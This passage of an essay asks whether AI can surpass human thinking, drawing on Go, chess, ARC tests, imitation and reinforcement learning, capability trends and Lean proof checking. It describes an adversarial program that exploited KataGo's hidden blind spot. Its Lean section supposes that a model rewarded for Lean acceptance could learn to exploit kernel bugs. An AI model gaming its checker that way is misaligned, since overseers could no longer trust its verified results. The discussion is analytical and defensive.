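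Because part of AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves, it could estimate how likely a person was to make this one. Press reports at the time, including *Wired*'s, put the estimate at one in ten thousand. Canaan and colleagues give a figure close to one in ten million, both for this move and for Lee's brilliant 78th move in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. The ten-million figure seems to be a later error. By either figure, the part of AlphaGo that imitated people would almost never have chosen the move. The search chose it because the positions that followed looked good. Imitation learning gave AlphaGo a starting point but did not limit the finished system to moves people would make.

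A creative move has to be valuable as well as new, and move 37 was both. Improbability alone isn't enough, because early in a game of Go there are more than 300 legal moves, and most are so terrible that a good player would almost never make them.

Experts still disagreed about whether to call the move creative. Canaan and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos did, while Jerry Kaplan, another computer scientist, put it down to clever programming. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised AlphaGo's makers too, and that he considered it creative. That is a fair answer to Kaplan. The programmers deserve credit for the method, but they couldn't have found the move themselves, so it is odd to credit them with its cleverness.

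Move 37 was therefore creative as a solution. But it gets the lowest grade, F-0, on the scale that *From Formulation to Articulation* proposes for choosing a problem, because people supplied the goal. AlphaGo could find a surprising way to win at Go, but it had no way to evaluate whether another game would be more interesting.

### What players learned from the programs

Players were learning from self-taught programs long before AlphaGo. In the early 1990s, TD-Gammon, an IBM program that learned backgammon mainly through self-play, came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games. For some opening rolls, it chose a different move from the one experts then favoured. Canaan and colleagues note that later computer analysis confirmed its choice, which is now standard.

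Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare each move with the best alternative. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also departed from earlier games more often, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before AlphaGo. If they had only memorised sequences the programs often play, one would expect less novelty.

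Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a related change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", or how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on the rest of the board. Among ordinary players, tension falls as skill rises, because beginners start many small fights they can't control. But professionals' games became more tense after AlphaGo, and more like those of Go programs. The players had apparently learned to leave more of the board unsettled, though they still make errors more often as fights accumulate.

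Programs can't account for all of this change. The rise began after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's match, though Cerioli and colleagues note that earlier, weaker search programs had appeared by then. Both studies used Go programs to evaluate human play, so "better" partly means "more like the program". The increase in variety may not last, since other work that Cerioli and colleagues cite found players converging on fewer patterns.

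Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people AlphaZero's chess ideas directly. They searched the numbers inside its network for patterns that separated the lines it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn from it and it was characteristic of AlphaZero's games rather than human ones. Then they picked positions that illustrated each pattern. Four grandmasters tried some of these positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The sample is small, and practice may explain part of the gain.

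These results give some support to David Deutsch's view that people can come to understand whatever a machine finds, at least when the ideas concern a game they have studied all their lives. But the results aren't evidence that people can learn to play as well as the programs, since professional Go players have been able to study with superhuman programs for years and still lose to them.

### The blind spot in KataGo

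KataGo is the strongest Go program that is free to download, and many professionals train with it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a program that on average plays far better than people also lacks serious weaknesses.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, with methods like AlphaZero's. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than copies of itself, and learned only from its own side's moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't inspect or change the numbers inside the network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win.

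The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 36 of 50 games.

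KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of each lost game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

The adversary is a terrible Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals who would easily beat those amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this. The adversary's 97% score against KataGo implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but its losses to amateurs imply a rating below theirs. This result, within a single board game, is the kind one would expect from Kevin Kelly's objection to a single scale of intelligence.

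People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the ring was already forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defence by training new adversaries against each.

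| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence 81% of the time at 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. Still, every defended program lost to some new attack, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer confirmed that two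 attacks that had looked different were also variations on it. A beginner can learn in minutes how to avoid such a capture, but KataGo did not learn this reliably from a great many examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is at fault, since a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never encounter the positions that would expose its error.

After AlphaGo's victories over Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that when an expert thinks such a program has blundered, we should conclude that the expert is wrong. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that it was probably "superhuman with bugs". He was right to add this, because his original rule works well for ordinary games but fails badly in positions designed to fool the program.

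Whether KataGo is superhuman is disputed, and one online discussion is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. If "superhuman" means better than every human under stated conditions, one of those conditions must now be that the opponent doesn't know the trick. Something similar happened in *Dota 2*, a team battle computer game. Canaan and colleagues report that OpenAI's program beat the world champions in 2019 and then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public, but that one team of humans beat it ten times in a row.

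For most intellectual work, weaknesses of this kind would not stop a machine from outthinking people. A physicist isn't playing against an opponent who looks for blind spots, and we judge scientists mainly by their best work. The weakness is still worrying because it was so well hidden. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they trained a program to look for weaknesses. A research system with an excellent record could also be systematically wrong about some kind of problem, and the error might last for a long time if nobody else was checking that kind of problem.

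### Why games are an easy case

Four features make games unusually suitable for machines. The rules are fixed and complete. Each game ends with a clear result. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so each practice game takes little time or computing power. And people have already defined the problem, which is how to win.

Varoquaux (2025) argues in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?* that these conditions explain reinforcement learning's success in Go and limit where it can be repeated. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself. If Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory had needed ten million experiments to learn which ones were worth doing, running one a day would have taken more than 27,000 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still have needed about 27 years.

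In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treat slow learning as one of the main obstacles to transformative AGI. Many human skills take years to acquire because each attempt depends on the result of the last. They thought machines would need new ways to simulate such practice or split it up. Assuming the necessary algorithms existed, they gave a 40% chance that people would invent a way for AI to learn faster than humans by 2043. That figure is a guess, but learning speed is a real obstacle wherever feedback is slow.

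Some of the four conditions are less strict than they look. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, played as well as AlphaZero without being given the rules to use in its search. It learned to predict the consequences of moves from experience, although it still needed a real game to practise on. Complete information isn't essential either, since programs have beaten professionals at poker, where players can't see one another's cards. Researchers have also used machine proofs to extend reinforcement learning to mathematics.

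Doing without a clear result has been much harder. In all of these cases, something outside the system determined whether an attempt had succeeded. A game program also never has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Scientists have to choose their problems, and it may take decades to find out whether a choice was good, which may depend on what other people do with the answer.

### The first-step fallacy

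In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating every success in AI as progress towards human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but climbing higher trees will never get it there, because the rest of the journey requires something of a different kind.

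Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes a similar argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies, and the first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks people who describe these systems this way overlook the obstacle of common sense, the vast and mostly unspoken knowledge of how the world works that people bring to every task.

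This is a good objection to the claim that superhuman chess shows superhuman science is coming, but it doesn't show that superhuman science isn't coming. Dreyfus and Mitchell show that success in one task doesn't establish a continuum. Whether there is one depends on the methods, which differ greatly between programs. Deep Blue's rules about pawns and kings were useless outside chess. AlphaZero's method worked in three games with hardly any changes, and reinforcement learning has since become part of how companies train language models, which handle far more of the common sense Mitchell had in mind than any game program did. Reinforcement learning has still worked best where attempts can be scored reliably.

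### Skill, learning and the ARC tests

Silver conceded in the MIT Technology Review interview that if someone changes the rules of a game, a person doesn't need another 2,000 years to work out how to play. François Chollet built a definition of intelligence on this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weighting, its score on a task is proportional to

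GD / (P + E),

where GD is how far the task differs from what the system has already met, P is the relevant knowledge built into it, and E is its experience. If a person reaches a certain strength at chess after 10,000 games and a program reaches it after 10 million, they will play each other as equals, but Chollet's measure rates the person as far more intelligent.

Learning efficiently doesn't matter in chess, because a program can play millions of practice games quickly. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, and needing millions of games to get there didn't make it a weaker player. Efficiency does matter when practice is scarce, as it is in most research, and it matters most when a problem is new and nobody has any examples to practise on.

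Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising one helps little with the next. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. The best systems now solve nearly all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%.

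The same model scored only 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation had introduced in March. This version replaces the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. The player must experiment to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. Humans can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test was released.

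In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports the latest results, two scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, both from 3 September 2026. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the foundation uses this score to compare models. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model retains from earlier in the game.

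Which score to use depends on the question. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, and on that comparison the best score doubled in six weeks. The 99.9% is more relevant to whether AI will outthink people, because that depends on what the whole system can do, and people also do better with a notebook. But the 99.9% would be misleading if OpenAI's features suited these games and helped little elsewhere, and we can't tell from the score whether that is the case.

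Even the lower score is strong evidence against the claim that machines can only master games they have practised millions of times. It is weaker evidence about Chollet's measure, because companies can train their models on the public examples and on similar games they make themselves, and that training counts towards E. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this training they did, so a high score could reflect efficient learning or extensive preparation.

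The games are also well within the reach of ordinary people, so a perfect score would show that a machine learns about as well as they do, which is far from outthinking the best scientists. Unlike chess and Go, ARC-AGI-3 makes the player find out what the goal is, a skill that matters for choosing questions. But every game has a goal that a player will find by looking hard enough, and a physicist choosing what to measure next has no such guarantee.

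## Whether improvement stops near the human level

AlphaZero learned chess and Go purely by self-play, without human games, whereas large language models start by imitating text that people wrote. This reliance on human text is the best reason to doubt premise 4 and expect AI to stop improving near the human level.

### The ceiling on imitation

Training rewards a model for assigning a higher probability to the writer's next word, whether or not the writer was right. A model trained on everything physicists wrote before 1911 would have said that mercury's electrical resistance near absolute zero levels off, falls smoothly or climbs again, each about as often as physicists had said so. A model that predicted the resistance would vanish abruptly, as it does, would have done worse in training, because nobody had written that.

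Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the ceiling exactly. Suppose k experts answer the same questions equally often, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A perfect imitator gives each answer with the average probability,

f(y|x) = (f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)) / k,

so its average score is the average of the experts' scores. If three doctors make the right diagnosis 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the imitator is right 80% of the time. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so a perfect imitator never beats its best teacher.

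### How a learner can pass its teachers

This proof assumes that the model gives each answer as often as people do, but users can change that with a setting called temperature, which controls how the software chooses among possible answers. At a very low temperature, it nearly always chooses the most probable one. Suppose ten chess players face the same position. Four find the right move and the other six make six different mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies plays the right move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, it plays the right move almost every time, because that was the players' most common choice.

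Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without telling them the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. At a very low temperature, the first two played at about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the strongest players it had learned from, which by the Elo formula means an expected score of about 95% against them. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions in which weak players tend to blunder.

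The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a 2000 player who does the same. Stronger players' moves varied less, so there was less random error for a vote to remove. Voting also can't remove a mistake that most of the experts make. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

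A model can also combine what different people know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained models on paragraphs about an invented world, written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, all the experts could share the same misconceptions, but each wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to a perfect score even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

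Their hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows that Ada's teacher was Bram, and another knows that Bram was born in Delft. Neither knows where Ada's teacher was born, but they could work it out together. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often occur together. When it wrote down the intermediate step (here, Bram's name), it answered more than 60% correctly.

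So the limit on imitation is closer to what all the writers could do together than to what the best of them could do alone. That limit is high, since no group of collaborators has ever included everyone who has published on physics. But in these experiments every correct answer followed from something an expert already knew, and Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery". Physicists in 1910, for example, couldn't have discovered superconductivity by combining what they already knew.

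Search goes further if there is a way to check the results. If a model's attempts at a proof succeed one time in 100, then 500 independent attempts will include at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

A program that checks proofs can pick out a valid one even if no person would have thought of it, as long as the model sometimes produces it.

When a model finds a valid proof, reinforcement learning makes that success easier to repeat. After training on the proof, the model may succeed in 20 of its next 500 attempts rather than five, and it can move on to problems that were previously too hard. The score depends on whether the proof is valid, so it sets no limit at the human level.

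*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers could not keep AI at a safe human level by training it only to imitate people. A language model imitates the writers of almost all available text rather than one person, and it can draw on more knowledge than any of them had. With added tools, it can search much faster than a person. Millions of copies could also exchange information quickly, while people have to talk or write to one another. The paper suggests that running many copies might be enough by itself to surpass human capabilities.

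They are right that imitation doesn't guarantee an upper limit on ability. But most of the advantages they list are in speed, number and breadth, which don't guarantee better choices of research problems. They were asking whether imitation makes AI safe, so they only had to show that an AI trained this way might exceed human ability.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are less optimistic about imitation. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data can't take AI much further in mathematics, programming and science. Developers have already used most of the best data, and new theorems and discoveries are by definition not in it. A system trained on ideas from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics as Newton did. To get beyond Newton, it would have needed to make predictions, test them in the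 world and learn from the results. Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly in this way, with rewards based on measurements such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results rather than on a person's judgment of their answers.

This would remove the ceiling on imitation wherever a suitable measurement exists, which is not the case for the choice of research problems.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

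Companies train language models with reinforcement learning mostly on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, the finished model may still depend on what it learned by imitation.

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt at a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

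1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 roughly measures how many it can solve at all. A hypothetical test with two problems shows how one measure can rise while the other falls.

| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

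Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared base models, which lacked this training, with trained versions. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem.

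A model that makes enough attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The programming results show the same pattern, and guessing almost never works in programming because a program has to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned quite high probability to the trained models' solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

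Yue and colleagues conclude that the training they studied made models better at finding reasoning they could already produce, but added nothing fundamentally new. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve. They limit their conclusion to current methods, and think that longer training or better exploration might change it.

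Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but not that this shows an absence of new abilities. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the best estimate of p is 1/8, and the estimated chance of success in 256 attempts is already

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 0.999999999999999.

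Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can lower pass@256 on other problems, because it concentrates the model's attempts on a few lines of reasoning. Most of the training goes into problems of this kind, so overall pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

Chen and colleagues looked for such gains in a model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers. During ordinary training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers then designed a method that trains mainly on problems the model has not yet solved. The table gives pass@256 for the base model, for a standard form of reinforcement learning and for their method.

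| Mathematics test | Base model | Standard training | Training on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The last column is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and weaker evidence that it widens that range. The gain over the base model is large only on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so ten percentage points is three problems. Chance also affects the results. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a solution that appears only after training isn't necessarily new.

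*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a more direct argument for new abilities. It argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps that a model can already carry out, and that these then combine into long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof more than a third of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the model has gained the ability to prove the theorem.

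The example also shows that whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program choosing words at random would write a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number. That is a reasonable cutoff for school and competition mathematics, but applying it to long proofs would mean counting an enormous improvement in reliability as a new ability.

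The most recent experiments haven't settled the matter. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a very small model through 13 stages of training on school arithmetic. They planted errors in its working and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal numbers. The classifier did about equally well at every stage, so training had apparently not changed how the model represented such errors. They conclude that reinforcement learning does not change the model's reasoning. But pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which would count as a wider range by Yue and colleagues' measure. The rise was only three of the 128 problems, so it isn't strong evidence for either side.

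*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on a larger model in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It calls the result decisive, which is much too strong, because on a test of 30 problems a fall of that size would be a single problem. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues more convincingly that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

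Reinforcement learning has produced new abilities elsewhere. AlphaZero started by playing random moves, and no feasible number of random games would have included a win against Stockfish. But it played tens of millions of practice games, while the models in these studies were small and trained fairly briefly. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the leading companies' systems, which receive far more training.

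Even if Yue and colleagues are right about all language models, the limit they describe is the range of the base model, which is not the same as the human level. If a base model can produce, once in a thousand attempts, a proof that no mathematician has found, then training it to produce that proof reliably takes it past people without widening its range. The limit matters more for work that nobody can check. A model asked for 256 research questions may produce an excellent one, but it will help only if someone can recognise it.

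### How long machines took to cross the human range

Progress on narrow tasks gives another test of premise 4. If the human level were a natural stopping point, progress should have slowed as machines approached it. AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans at several tasks. Chess took about 49 years and Go more than 30. Programs took about 21 years to reach the level of top professionals in the computer game *StarCraft*. They took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising objects in ImageNet photographs.

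The times for chess and Go are evidence against Yudkowsky's view that an ordinary person and Einstein are very close together on the scale of intelligence. Chess programs took half a century to get from beginner to champion level. The ImageNet figure fits his view better, though the gap between an untrained and a trained labeller of photographs is hardly comparable to the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. Years are also a poor measure of these gaps, because they depend on how fast computers improved and how many people worked on the problem.

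In board games, progress did not stop at the top of the human range. The best chess programs are now far stronger than any human. In Go, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, and about a year and a half later AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Nothing in either game's record suggests that the human champion's level was a particular obstacle for the programs.

However, the sample is biased, because AI Impacts can give a crossing time only for tasks on which machines have crossed the range of human performance, or nearly crossed it. If AI were permanently stuck just below the best humans at choosing scientific problems, that task would be missing from the sample. These cases therefore refute a general barrier at the human level, but they can't show that no task has one.

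### Trends up to September 2026

So far, measures of the general ability of systems based on language models have not begun to flatten, as they should have if the systems were levelling off near the human level. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. Another is the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

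| Date | System | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 12 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | at least 16 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | |

The index figures come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has calculated for the period since 2024.

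In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The latest part of this trend is therefore a lower bound, and it can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since.

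The sharpest rise was on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. The news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated, meaning it can no longer tell the best systems apart. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, but no plausible correction could account for such a large rise.

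### What extending a trend assumes

If METR's time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would have to double about seven times to reach tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. That would happen around the middle of 2028 if each doubling takes four months, or in the spring of 2030 if each takes seven months, which was about the average between 2019 and 2025. Both dates assume that the causes of past growth continue.

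*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives figures for how fast those causes were growing in early 2025. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training, such as better ways of using tools, were worth roughly another factor of three a year. Multiplied together, these amount to about a 40-fold increase in effective computing power each year.

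Computing power can't grow at that rate for long unless spending grows too. Five more years at 4.5 times a year would make the largest training run about 1,800 times as big. If the largest run today costs a billion dollars and the price of computing halves every two years, that future run would cost about 330 billion dollars. Companies have been willing to pay so far. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about 725 billion dollars for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Five more years of such growth would bring their yearly spending to over 12 trillion dollars, about a tenth of what the world now produces. To keep funding that growth, investors would have to see extraordinary profits long before then.

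Data is the other constraint. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) lists the finite supply of human writing among the ways people still limit what AI can do. Models also learn inefficiently from small specialised collections, and their training depends on algorithms that human researchers find. Yang shows that a model can extend the supply by producing useful training text from a fixed amount of human data. Reinforcement learning also produces new data, but it needs tasks that somebody can score. The trends could therefore continue in programming and mathematics but flatten in philosophy.

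Better algorithms may also become harder to find, as Thorstad argues about ideas in general. But for AI to stop at the human level, the money, the data or the ideas would have to run out at about the time it got there. This could happen by coincidence for any one task, but it is very unlikely for all tasks at once, because machines pass people at different tasks decades apart.

### Tests with known answers

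None of these measures can show how far a system has gone beyond people. The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems knew the answers, so a perfect score shows only that a system can solve problems people had already solved. The 43 problems come from many specialities, so few mathematicians, if any, could solve them all alone, and GPT-6 Astra probably has more breadth than any individual. But the score doesn't show that it is better than each problem's writer in that writer's own field. It also doesn't distinguish between two systems that solve every problem, even if one could also solve a thousand harder ones.

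Mistakes in a test's official answers make this worse. If 3% of them are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a system that reproduces the official mistakes scores higher. Such errors can be common even in a careful test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

METR's time horizon has a related limit. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so a task that nobody can complete has no length. The Epoch Capabilities Index can in principle keep rising as long as someone supplies harder tests. But like a list of chess programs' ratings, it compares systems with one another and doesn't show where the best human would rank.

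Chess avoids this difficulty because a program can play a person directly, and neither needs to know the best move in advance. The nearest equivalent in research is a problem that people have failed to solve but whose solution they can check if a machine finds it.

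## Mathematics as a test beyond games

Mathematics is far more open than chess because it has no fixed list of moves. A mathematician can bring any idea to a problem, including one that nobody has defined yet, and often doesn't know whether the statement she is trying to prove is true. But a proof written out in full is either valid or not, so mathematics tests premise 5 on open-ended work while keeping the reliable marking that search and reinforcement learning need. It is a weaker test of whether AI can choose problems, because the best-known AI results of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked long before.

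Those results came quickly. In May a language model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture in geometry, and in November a mathematician working with another model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is easier to establish whether the proofs are valid than how much of the work the models did or how often they failed at other problems.

### What a Lean check establishes

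In Lean, both the statement of a theorem and its proof are computer code. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms. An article in the Hindustan Times points out that the kernel is an older kind of software than a language model and applies its rules literally. It does not accept an argument just because it sounds right. Even if a model produces thousands of faulty proofs, people only have to trust the one that the kernel accepts.

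The kernel doesn't catch everything, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on, uses three standard axioms, but a file can declare others and so assume what it claims to prove. This is easy to detect because a Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem. A file can also contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step, or use shortcuts that require trusting much more software than the kernel.

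The hardest fault to spot is a statement that doesn't mean what its readers think. For instance, if 2 and 3 are natural numbers in Lean, then 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this might state a famous conjecture in a form that is trivially true, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Only a person who knows the subject can confirm that the code states the real conjecture.

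The kernel may have bugs too, and they matter more when a machine is searching for proofs. The adversary that beat KataGo found a weakness that nobody had exploited in years of public play. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work could likewise learn to exploit a bug in Lean. In a Lean community discussion (2025), one user recalled that when someone proposed a system for verified proofs, other members immediately thought of ways to cheat it. The usual precaution is to check a proof with several kernels written in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to all have the same bug.

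### The unit-distance conjecture

Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how large this number can be. On a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. If the spacing shrinks to 1/√65, each has 16, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each of these sums gives eight directions. With well-chosen spacings for larger and larger grids, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any positive ε, the number of pairs should stay below

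n^(1 + ε)

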